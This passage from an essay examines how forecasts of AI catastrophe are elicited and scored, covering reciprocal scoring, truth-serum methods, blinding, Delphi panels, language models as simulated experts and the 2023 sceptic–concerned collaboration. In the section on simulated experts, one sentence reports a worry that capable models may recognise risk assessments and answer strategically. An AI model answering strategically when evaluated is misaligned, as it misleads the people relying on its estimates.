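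The payments measure only the experts' skill at forecasting AI progress, so they don't establish that the experts are right about extinction. Smith and Brown from the previous section both gave an 80% chance that AI would do nearly all office work by 2035, but disagreed about how dangerous that would be. If AI does take over office work by then, the quadratic rule pays each of them 0.96. Jones, who gave it only a 10% chance, gets 0.19, although he agrees with Smith about how dangerous such AI would be.

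The camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were in a similar position to Smith and Brown because they nearly agreed on whether powerful AI would arrive this century. Benchmark results therefore test a part of the argument on which the camps mostly agreed.

Short-term surprises can still matter to a long-term forecast. In LEAP's ninth survey, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity within any five-year period before 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who holds both forecasts should become more worried on learning that progress has been rapid. Between LEAP's first and eighth surveys, superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 by 0.39 on a ten-level scale and experts raised theirs by 0.20, which roughly halved the gap between them. Because the scale measures how important a technology is,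 these increases don't necessarily mean that either group came to see AI as more dangerous.

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, so a "yes" would clearly favour the experts. The outcomes of questions about catastrophe will be much less useful for judging who was more accurate. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% under rapid progress and 0.08% under slow progress. If none happens, a forecaster who reported 1% will receive $99.99 of a possible $100 under the quadratic rule, and one who reported 0.08% will receive less than a cent more.

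## Scoring forecasts that cannot be checked in time

An organiser can't wait until 2100 to pay for a forecast about 2100. If the forecast is of human extinction, paying by outcome also gives forecasters a reason to report 0%, because they can collect only if humanity survives. Several methods avoid both problems by paying forecasters according to what other people say, which the organiser can find out within days.

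### Predicting the other group

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed recruiting people with good forecasting records and dividing them into two groups that don't communicate. Both groups forecast the same event. The organiser then pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

Suppose Smith and Jones are in different groups. If Smith expects Jones's group to research the question and report honestly, and has no reason to think their evidence differs from his, his best guess at their median is his own estimate of the truth. Jones reasons the same way about Smith's group. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an option people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

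Forecasters rewarded for agreeing could also settle on a worse answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can write 0 without doing any work, find 100 million with a quick search, or reach 500 million through serious modelling. If they win a prize only when all three agree, each of these answers is stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Anna always does the modelling, and the others know that somebody will, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too.

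That solution depends on a prize that requires everyone to agree. In two groups of 50 where payment depends on distance from the median, one conscientious forecaster hardly moves the median, so if everyone else writes 0, a lazy forecaster still does best by writing 0. Karger and colleagues suggest safeguards such as having judges rate explanations and keeping team membership anonymous so that friends can't coordinate.

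Forecasters may also have an incentive to ignore evidence that only they have. Suppose Jones finds an untranslated article that raises his credence from 2% to 10%. If he expects the other group to miss it and say 2%, he scores best by reporting 2%. Karger and colleagues answer that somebody in a large team will probably find the article. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the payment depends on the median, so whoever finds the article must also convince about half the team.

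### What the experiments tested

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants ten questions about the end of that month, covering subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the first, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes won $100 each. In the second, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the researchers awarded the prizes by lottery and didn't score the forecasts.

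The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, relative to the average error of the unscored group. Lower numbers mean greater accuracy.

| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Unscored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

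People scored against outcomes and people scored against superforecasters' forecasts were almost equally accurate on the middle estimate, and both groups were more accurate than the unscored group. Across the whole range of estimates, the group scored against outcomes did slightly better than the group scored against superforecasters' forecasts (p = 0.03).

This is good evidence that people forecast well when they try to match an accurate panel. It is weaker evidence about two groups that are each trying to match the other, because the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. Some of the improvement may also have come from the instructions, which told participants that the best way to match the panel was to be as accurate as possible, but told the unscored group to answer as they would among friends. The questions came with links to past data and gave people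 little reason to let their values affect their answers.

The second study did use two teams that were trying to match each other. In August 2020, about two dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 if policy didn't change and under 13 other policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). But this agreement didn't mean they had the death toll right. Their combined median forecast for deaths without a policy change was 280,000 in 2020 and 110,212 in 2021, while the actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and just under 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021.

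In an anonymous survey afterwards, twelve of the nineteen respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference at 15%. Some said they thought the other group might be biased, and others had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's even if it was wrong. A 15% change would turn a forecast of 2% into 2.3%, which hardly matters. The temptation to misreport would be much greater in a dispute like the one over AI, where a forecaster may expect the other group's median to be eight times their own.

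### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) offers a way to pay for honest answers without a panel of proven forecasters. Respondents choose one of several answers and also predict what share of people will choose each one. Someone who chooses answer k receives

score = ln(A_k / G_k) + w × Σ_j A_j × ln(y_j / A_j)

A_k is the share of respondents who chose k, and G_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The respondent's own prediction for answer j is y_j, and w is a positive weight. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second term penalizes inaccurate predictions of the shares and is zero for a perfect prediction.

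The first term encourages honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Suppose the question is whether the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 5%, and everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 60% or 20% of people believe "yes". A person who believes "yes" should consider the 60% case three times as likely as the 20% case, and so predict that 50% will say "yes". A person who believes "no" should predict 33%.

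If the true share is 60%, the geometric mean of the "yes" predictions is 0.425. A "yes" answer then scores ln(0.6/0.425), or 0.34, and a "no" answer scores −0.34. If the true share is 20%, "yes" scores −0.59 and "no" scores 0.24. Each person's expected first term is the average of these scores, weighted by how likely that person thinks each case is.

| What the person believes | Expected payment for saying "yes" | Expected payment for saying "no" |
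|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| "No" | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do best by answering honestly if they expect everyone else to be honest. The proof requires respondents to start from the same prior, as they do here, and to update it correctly, treating their own opinions as evidence. It also requires enough respondents that no single answer noticeably changes the shares.

The assumption of a shared prior is doubtful for AI risk, given how far the XPT's strongest believers in the risk overestimated other people's forecasts. Suppose the true share in the example is 60%, but those who believe "yes" predict 80% instead of 50%. A "yes" answer then earns 0.06, while "no" earns 0.21. When people overestimate how many others agree with them, their own answer becomes less surprising, so the opposite answer earns more.

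Karger and colleagues cite an experiment by Frank and colleagues (2017) in which Prelec's method improved honesty in online surveys. The method would help when a campaigner exaggerates, but not when fear has already raised someone's credence, because it rewards that person for reporting the raised credence honestly.

### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast is used in place of the outcome to score earlier ones, because the last forecaster has seen the most information. The organiser uses a logarithmic rule to pay earlier forecasters for improving on the forecast before theirs.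 Someone who moves the forecast from 10% to 4% gains if the final forecast is 3% and loses if it is 20%. Copying the previous forecast earns nothing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because they might otherwise try to influence the forecast that determines their pay. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if there are enough informed forecasters and they are rational, share a prior and have evidence that is independent of one another's given the outcome.

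An ordinary prediction market could also settle at its own final price, but *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble, since the asset has no underlying value. One market it discusses correctly predicted the results of 75% of attempts to replicate earlier studies. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected payment to depend on the results, so their accuracy doesn't show that a self-settling market works.

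### Predicting other forecasters in the XPT

Before the XPT began, Karger and colleagues' *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* described how to use reciprocal scoring for distant risks. Whenever forecasters answered a question that would take years to resolve, they would also predict the other team's median answer. The organiser could score this prediction almost immediately.

XPT participants likewise gave their own forecasts and predicted other people's. The Forecasting Research Institute experimented with bonuses for participants who both predicted others' forecasts accurately and wrote persuasive explanations. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI.

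One explanation is that they had better judgment. To predict what other people will say, forecasters have to understand arguments they themselves reject and notice where their own views are unusual. These abilities should also help them judge how likely an event is, which would be a reason to trust the lower estimates.

But people with low estimates may also have found it easier to predict the others' estimates, since both groups' medians were low. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.1% and 20%, and each assumes that everyone agrees with them. The first misses the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 0.28 percentage points and the experts' median of 3% by 2.9. The second misses them by 19.6 and 17, so the first would score far better if errors were measured in percentage points. Their errors are more similar as ratios. The first forecaster is too low by factors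 of 3.8 and 30, and the second is too high by factors of 53 and 6.7.

Short-run accuracy did not correlate with long-run forecasts, which gives little support to the idea that lower estimates reflect better judgment. A more direct test would check whether, among participants with similar risk estimates, those who better predicted others' forecasts in 2022 were also more accurate on the resolved questions.

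Reciprocal scoring also works best when teams share what they know, and several participants complained that this was difficult in the XPT. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, wrote that having 59 questions spread attempts at persuasion too thinly, and that he would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, another participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of their reasoning. Under these conditions, evidence that one person finds is unlikely to affect the team's median.

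### A consensus can include values

In the XPT's defence, Astral Codex Ten pointed out that most of the monetary rewards were for persuading others, guessing their forecasts, or forecasting intermediate events such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange.

Paying forecasters to predict a panel's median answers the objection that nobody can spend a prize after extinction, but it doesn't ensure that the forecasts are honest. Suppose everyone on the panel believes the probability of catastrophe is 2% but says 6% because the stakes are high. A forecaster who is paid to predict the median should say 6%, even if they don't share the panel's values. If the panel instead understates the risk to avoid sounding alarmist, the forecaster should understate it too.

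A model in *Reciprocal Scoring* can be adapted to show how far the prize corrects such distortions. Let t be the probability a forecaster would report without a prize for agreement, and m the average they expect others to report. They choose a report f to minimise

a × (f − t)² + b × (f − m)²

where a is how much they care about reporting t and b is the size of the prize. The best report is

f = (a × t + b × m) / (a + b)

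Karger and colleagues assume that t is an honest and unbiased estimate, but the formula is the same if t includes an exaggeration. Suppose that without the prize one group would report 2% and the other 6%, and that b is three times a. If each group is paid for closeness to the other, they will report about 3.7% and 4.3%. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 0.6, but the average remains 4%. A larger prize would narrow the gap further without changing the average. Any exaggeration due to the groups' values would therefore still affect the forecasts, even when the groups nearly agree.

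The method discourages an individual from exaggerating if the rest of the group is honest, and a larger prize gives people more reason to gather evidence, which may improve t. But it doesn't remove an exaggeration that everyone shares. If both groups would report 6% without the prize, they will still report 6% with it. A newcomer who believes 2% and wants to be honest will report 5% when b is three times a.

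The XPT reduced this problem by asking participants for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts. Someone could report 0.1% as their own forecast and still earn a reward for predicting a median of 3%. But this reward gives them no direct reason to report their own forecast honestly.

Karger and colleagues prefer superforecasters for the panel partly because outsiders should find it hard to infer their political leanings. A forecaster who can't tell which way a panel leans has no reason to adjust for it. But the XPT's medians for AI risk are now public, so participants in another tournament could use them as starting points without examining the arguments.

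### When a vote share became a probability

LEAP instead asked respondents to predict other people's judgments. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one "as best matching the general level of AI progress". In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks.

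Experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) and the institute's announcement presented these figures as probabilities when the results came out in November 2025. The announcement said the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) first objected that even the slow scenario involved a great deal of progress, and argued that the report should say which scenario would *best match* reality. A co-author of the report accepted the second point. On 20 November, Bouchard added that the answers might not be probabilities. For example, a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election.

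The blogger titotal took the problem up with the institute. By 2 December it had changed the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Titotal published a full analysis a few days later, arguing that respondents could easily have confused three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
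- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

In one of titotal's examples, a person gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% likely to choose it otherwise. Their probability that the panel will choose "rapid" should therefore be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

The third question, which the survey actually asked, also depends on the scoring rule. Let p be the probability of rapid progress, s1 the share who will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and s0 the share who will choose it otherwise. According to titotal, the institute scored answers by squared error, which makes the average expected share the best answer:

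p × s1 + (1 − p) × s0

With p = 23%, s1 = 90% and s0 = 20%, this is again about 36%. If the score depended on the absolute error instead, the best answer would be the median of the possible shares, which is 20%. A person should therefore give a different number under each scoring rule, even if their beliefs stay the same.

Under squared error, a respondent's best answer equals p, their probability of rapid progress, if the whole panel will recognise rapid progress when it happens and nobody will report it otherwise. If the respondent expects 90% of the panel to report rapid progress when it happens (s1) and 20% to report it when it doesn't (s0), an answer of 23% implies a p of only about 4%. Nobody can convert the answers into probabilities of rapid progress without knowing what respondents expected from the panel. Some respondents probably ignored the panel and gave p directly. One superforecaster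 later said he had misread the question this way.

The report's author defended the design because it let the institute reward accuracy. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the institute will be able to count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that if an expert will call progress rapid whatever happens, that expert's prediction of other experts' answers may be more useful than the expert's own opinion. Those are reasonable arguments for asking about the panel, but its expected vote share still isn't the probability of rapid progress. The error affected one of the report's 18 questions and doesn't undermine its forecasts of measured quantities such as electricity use.

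The vote may also depend on values. The survey told respondents that some abilities might advance quickly and others slowly, and asked them to choose the best match overall. If by 2030 AI makes great scientific discoveries but still can't do much housework, two panelists could agree on every fact and choose different scenarios because they care about different abilities. A respondent predicting the vote has to predict those preferences as well as AI's progress.

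Titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of rapid progress (p), and then asking what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid (s1). The institute could also ask what share would choose "rapid" if progress were slower (s0). It could then check whether each person's three answers imply the vote share that person predicts, and pay for the accuracy of that prediction in 2030.

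## Blinding forecasters, sources and judges

Scoring rules change what a forecaster gains from a distorted answer, while blinding withholds the information that would distort it. Researchers blind patients in a drug trial by not telling them whether they are taking the drug or a sugar pill. An organiser of AI forecasts can hide four things.

| What the organiser hides | From whom | Which route it can block |
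|---|---|---|
| Other people's forecasts | Forecasters | Report (pressure to agree) and credence (drifting towards a number someone exaggerated) |
| Who is making an argument | Forecasters | Credence (loyalty or dislike) and report (nobody has to defend their side in public) |
| What the answer is for | Forecasters and analysts | Report and credence (favouring answers that push the result one way) |
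| Whose forecast it is | Graders | Neither directly, but it keeps the grader's values out of the score |

None of this helps with an ambiguous question. A respondent who has no idea what anyone else thinks must still decide what "catastrophe" means.

### Forecasting before looking

Suppose Smith, Jones and Brown all believe the probability of some AI disaster is 2%, but Smith posts 20% to get attention. Jones and then Brown each move a third of the way from their own view to the median of the forecasts already posted. Jones sees 20% and posts 8%. Brown sees a median of 14% and posts 6%. The median of the three forecasts is 8%. If nobody could see the other forecasts before making their own, the median would be 2%.

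XPT participants forecasted alone before joining teams. Metaculus' *FAQ* describes a similar rule. The platform hides its community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, for a while after a question opens, because the first few forecasts might bias later ones.

Jones and Brown weren't necessarily wrong to change their forecasts, since Smith might have known something they didn't. It therefore makes sense to hide forecasts only at first, then let people see them and revise their own. The organiser keeps the private forecasts and can check how much discussion changed them.

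Forecasts made in private may still not be independent. Superforecasters in the XPT were better than experts at predicting what superforecasters would say, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting what experts would say. Hadshar notes that this may be because superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. If so, some of their private forecasts already reflected their colleagues' views.

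### Arguments without names

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, hides experts' identities from one another. Experts send their estimates and reasons to a facilitator, who returns a summary without names. They then revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. Experts can change their minds without colleagues noticing, and they have to judge each argument without knowing which camp it came from.

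The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is similar but doesn't aim for consensus. Experts answer privately, see one another's estimates without names, discuss the differences, and answer privately again. The facilitator then averages the second answers. If the experts meet for the discussion, only their estimates stay anonymous.

Removing names also removes information. If someone claims that a certain step in making a virus is easy, it matters whether they have ever done it. The facilitator could keep some of this information by replacing the name with a label such as "a virologist", but a label such as "AI alignment researcher" reveals a person's probable camp as well as their expertise. Readers can often guess the camp from the argument even without a label.

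Each camp in the 2023 adversarial collaboration relied on its own trusted sources, which could have been reasonable deference or loyalty. An organiser could help distinguish the two by showing both camps true and false factual claims, each attributed at random to a sceptic, a worried researcher or nobody. The organiser would also need to show claims with their real authors' names. The deference would be reasonable if real names helped readers separate true claims from false ones, but not if readers simply believed whatever their own side appeared to say.

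A participant can be anonymous in print without being anonymous to the other participants. In their report, the 2023 project's researchers used the aliases "Blake" and "Yael" for participants. Such an alias may help someone speak frankly to the researchers, since the public won't know who said it. But it doesn't affect how other participants hear the argument if they know who is speaking.

The facilitator who summarises the experts' comments isn't blinded either. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that summarising many experts' comments over several rounds can introduce bias, and that consensus methods tend to lose conditional detail. An expert who writes "10% if governments do nothing, 1% if they act" may be summarised as saying 5%, which leaves out the most useful part of their answer, how much the probability depends on government action.

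Participants also drop out, and some Delphi studies have lost more than 90% of them. Suppose five experts say 2% and five say 20%, which gives a median of 11%. If three of the experts who said 20% get tired of the process and leave, the median falls to 2%, and the panel appears to have converged even though nobody has changed their mind.

Not every Delphi study on AI asks for probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) invited 32 experts to name research topics in AI forecasting and rate their importance and feasibility, and 15 took part. How important a topic is depends partly on the rater's values. Anonymity may have made the ratings franker, but it couldn't remove those values from them.

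### Hiding which way the answer points

A physicist who measures a constant and gets an unexpected value will look for mistakes, and may stop looking once the value seems right. Blind analysis is meant to prevent this. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives an early example, Dunnington's measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle that he didn't measure accurately until he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish.

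Software can also hide a result from the people analyzing it. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes a method in which a program adds a fixed, secret number to the result. If the true result is 5.2 and the secret number is 1.7, the physicists see 6.9, so they can't tell whether a correction brings them closer to the value they expected. The analysis is fully blind only if they agree to accept whatever result appears when the program removes the secret number.

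The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in *Nature* in 2015 that other sciences should use blind analysis too. In a Stanford News interview (2015), MacCoun called it particularly valuable for highly politicised topics. Researchers may analyse the data further after seeing the result, but they must label that work "post-blind" so that readers trust it less.

The evidence that blinding improves results is weaker than blinding's reputation suggests. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (Golub, 2023) questions whether physicists need it, in reply to a review by Klein and Roodman that argued for it. Even their review claimed only circumstantial evidence that bias had affected past measurements. MacCoun wanted researchers to test blind analysis as they would any other treatment.

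People who *analyse* AI forecasts could easily adopt blinding. In the 2023 project, the ratio between the two camps' forecasts was much larger for medians than for means, and an analyst who knows this can choose the more striking number. To prevent this, a colleague could shuffle the labels "sceptical" and "concerned" among the 22 participants, so that any gap the analyst saw would be due to chance. The analyst would choose the type of average and the rules for dropping faulty answers before the colleague restored the labels. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that blinding needs at least two people, one who hides the outcome and one who plans the analysis.

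Blinding forecasters is much harder than blinding physicists. A physicist's data already exist, so a program can disguise them by adding a secret number, but a forecast comes from the forecaster's own judgment, which can't be disguised from them. The organiser can only hide how the forecast will be used.

Some AI risk models make it possible in principle to blind experts to the total risk they are helping to estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, describes a method that divides a risk such as an AI-assisted cyberattack into parts. Experts help to estimate how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. A security specialist could estimate one part without seeing the others or the total, so they couldn't adjust their answer until the total matched a number they already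 had in mind.

Forecasters could still guess which way their answers move the total. If the model multiplies the parts together, anyone who wants a higher total knows to raise every answer. It is also hard to ask how much AI helps an attacker without revealing that the question is about AI risk. An organiser could leave AI out and ask only how long a task takes a skilled person, but would then have to estimate AI's effect some other way. Participants in the workshop thought meaningful estimates require people who know both the field and AI. If they're right, hiding a question's purpose can remove context that an expert needs.

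### Who marks the forecasts

If forecasters grade their own predictions, their values can affect the scores. In February 2026 the AI 2027 team graded the predictions in its own scenario. Authors have an advantage as graders because they know what they meant by an unclear sentence, but they also have a reputation to protect.

For a prediction such as a benchmark score this matters little, since anyone can look up the answer. It matters more for a story about how the world will change. Suppose a scenario contains 20 predictions, of which 10 came true, 6 failed and 4 are too vague to call. Leaving out the vague ones gives a success rate of 62.5%. An author who remembers meaning the vague ones in the sense that came true will report 70%, and a hostile critic who counts them as failures will report 50%. (These numbers are invented, and don't describe AI 2027.)

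On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions. For the questions it considers most important, the platform may appoint a "resolution council" of one or more judges named in the question's rules. Forecasters therefore don't grade themselves, but the judges aren't blind, because they can look up what the community predicted. A blind grader would receive the rules and the evidence, decide what happened, and only then learn who had forecast what.

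Even an independent grader needs the option of leaving a question unresolved, and this can distort forecasts. One Metaculus question asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. By late February they probably had, but nobody could confirm it. If the question had stayed open, it could only have ended as "yes" or "ambiguous", and Metaculus doesn't score ambiguous questions. Forecasters could then have raised their probability of "yes" at no risk, so Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous. Questions about whether AI caused a disaster could have the same problem if a clear case would settle them but a suspected one would leave them open for years.

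Blind grading would be difficult for well-known forecasts because many graders would recognise a passage from AI 2027 even without its authors' names. Mixing its predictions with those of sceptics, and rewriting them all in the same plain form, would help a little. It would be easier to have everyone answer the same precise questions in advance, as respondents did in the 2025 survey that included three of the AI Futures Project's staff.

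### Language models as simulated experts

Human experts are expensive and hard to blind, so some researchers have tried replacing them with language models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a Delphi panel of 50 "virtual experts", all copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers assigned the copies 40 roles, such as technology futurist or economist. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) used a similar method to forecast the future of generative AI. It presents the study as a test of a method that might one day allow long-range forecasting without human experts, but doesn't claim that the models match them.

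At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, some participants distrusted simulated experts because there was so little evidence that they work. There was also a strong desire to find out whether they do, since few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. The report calls it promising that some simulated estimates correlate highly with those of human experts. (One of its authors, Malcolm Murray, has used simulated experts in his own risk model.) But a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are right. A model that gives 1%, 2% and 3% where human experts give 10%, 20% and 30% correlates with them perfectly. The report acknowledges that nobody has settled how accurate the models' estimates are in absolute terms, and that human experts disagree so much that even the standard of comparison is uncertain.

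A panel of 50 copies also contains much less information than 50 people. If each pair of estimates has a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them reduces random error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates would. With n = 50 and ρ = 0.8, that is about 1.2. Nobody should take the figure of 0.8 as a measurement, but copies of one model probably share most of their mistakes, even when they play different roles.

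A model simulating an expert has no colleagues to please and no career to protect, but it may not be blind, because its training text can include published forecasts of AI risk, the arguments of both camps and the names of the people who made them. The organiser can keep one copy of the model from seeing another's answer, but can't remove what all the copies learned in training. A model told to answer as an AI safety researcher may simply reproduce what such researchers tend to write, including any exaggeration. Removing the roles to avoid this problem might make the estimates worse, however, since Jackson and colleagues report that expert roles improved models' outputs in one study.

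Forecasters can also have a conflict of interest. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A company that trains a model can influence how that model talks about the dangers of AI. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models may recognise when someone is using them to assess AI risk, and answer strategically. Policymakers may distrust the results even if they are accurate.

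Models may be more useful for testing a blinding procedure than for replacing the panel. An organiser can give the same argument to many fresh copies of a model, attribute it to a sceptic for half of them and to a worried researcher for the rest, and compare the forecasts. Each copy sees only one version, whereas a person who read both would remember the first. If the forecasts differ, the names may affect human readers too, and the organiser can remove them before the panel sees the argument.

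## Adversarial collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters

Adversarial collaboration brings together people who disagree, whereas blinding hides names and numbers that might sway a forecaster. Before anyone has seen the evidence, the participants decide jointly, usually with a neutral umpire, what evidence would count for or against each of their views.

### How the method works

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, used adversarial collaboration to study a common error. People who read about a politically active woman often say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which can't be true. Hertwig claimed that the error disappears if researchers ask about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like her are bank tellers. Kahneman disagreed. Hertwig also suspected that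 some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as meaning everyone in either group, so he proposed clearer phrases. Both predicted the results for each phrase, and Mellers arbitrated. Asking about frequencies didn't remove the error by itself, but the error disappeared when the researchers used Hertwig's phrases and also removed the filler items. Kahneman and Hertwig still interpreted the findings differently.

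The paper presented the method as new. An *Erratum* (2001) four months later credited Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke with an earlier collaboration of the same kind. Latham and Erez had got conflicting results on whether people are more committed to goals they helped to set, and they designed four experiments together that explained the difference.

Philip Tetlock's group has adapted adversarial collaboration to forecasting. As Rosenberg and colleagues describe it, each side must first show it can state the other's view fairly, ideally to the other's satisfaction. Both sides then agree which data would move each of them towards the other. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, propose that rival schools also make "reputational bets", in which they stake their reputations on how far they will change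 their minds. A scorecard would give them a reason to honour the bets.

This procedure should reveal when people are arguing about values while appearing to argue about facts. Suppose Smith calls AI a grave danger and Jones calls it a minor one. If the umpire asks what each expects to happen and they make the same predictions, they must differ about how bad some outcome would be. Restating the other side's case can reveal this too. If Smith rejects every summary of his view until Jones writes "even a small chance is too much", both can see that Smith's argument was about how bad the outcome would be.

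Adversarial collaboration is less likely to detect the influence of values that have already shaped what a forecaster believes. If dread has led Smith to sincerely believe in a 20% risk, he will propose tests in good faith, and an umpire may notice a problem only when Smith explains away the results.

Rivals have a strong motive to look for flaws in each other's predictions. In a passage that the philosopher Mayo quotes, Ceci and colleagues (2025) argue that this should make people more confident in the conclusions rivals reach together. But a test needs a prediction from every side. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that the compromises this requires can produce experiments on peripheral predictions. AI forecasters face a similar risk, because the events they can check soon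 may have little to do with the catastrophe they disagree about.

### The project of 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration on AI risk ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues reported it in 2024, and a peer-reviewed article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

All 11 sceptics had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and the organisers chose them partly for the quality of their written reasoning. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to forecast more than 10%. To find this group, the organisers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely.

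Participants argued on an online forum and proposed cruxes. Every two weeks, each also had a one-hour video call with someone from the other camp, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when exchanges became combative. The organisers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours in total and the median concerned participant spent 31.

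The forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed as follows.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Forecast closest to the other camp | 3% | 2% | 4% | 2.4% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so whether they moved towards the concerned group depends on which average is used. The mean fell because of one forecaster. The highest initial forecast among the sceptics was 3%, and none of them ended above 2%, so the person who gave it came down by at least one percentage point. That is more than the group's net fall, which was about 0.9 points summed across all 11 people. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error.

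### News or argument?

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments may explain only some of these changes. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had just come out, and regulation suddenly seemed more likely. Their forecasts fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and a fifth had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive. The sixth gave no reason.

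The three participants who mentioned policy lowered their forecasts by a combined 38 percentage points. The whole concerned group's forecasts fell by about 51 points in total, so these three account for about three-quarters of the fall in the mean. The policy news explains somewhat less than that, because the participant who went from 60% to 30% said policy was only part of the reason. The news may also explain the change in the median, which in a group of 11 is a single person's forecast, since one of the three went from 25% to 20%, just as the median did.

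A control group would have helped to separate the effect of the news from that of the discussions. The organisers could have recruited a second set of sceptical and concerned forecasters, asked for their forecasts on the same two dates, and kept them from meeting. If the second concerned group's forecasts had also fallen by about five points, the discussions would have had little to do with the drop. Without that comparison, it's also possible that the discussions changed forecasters' minds without their noticing, and that forecasters cited the news because it was easier to remember.

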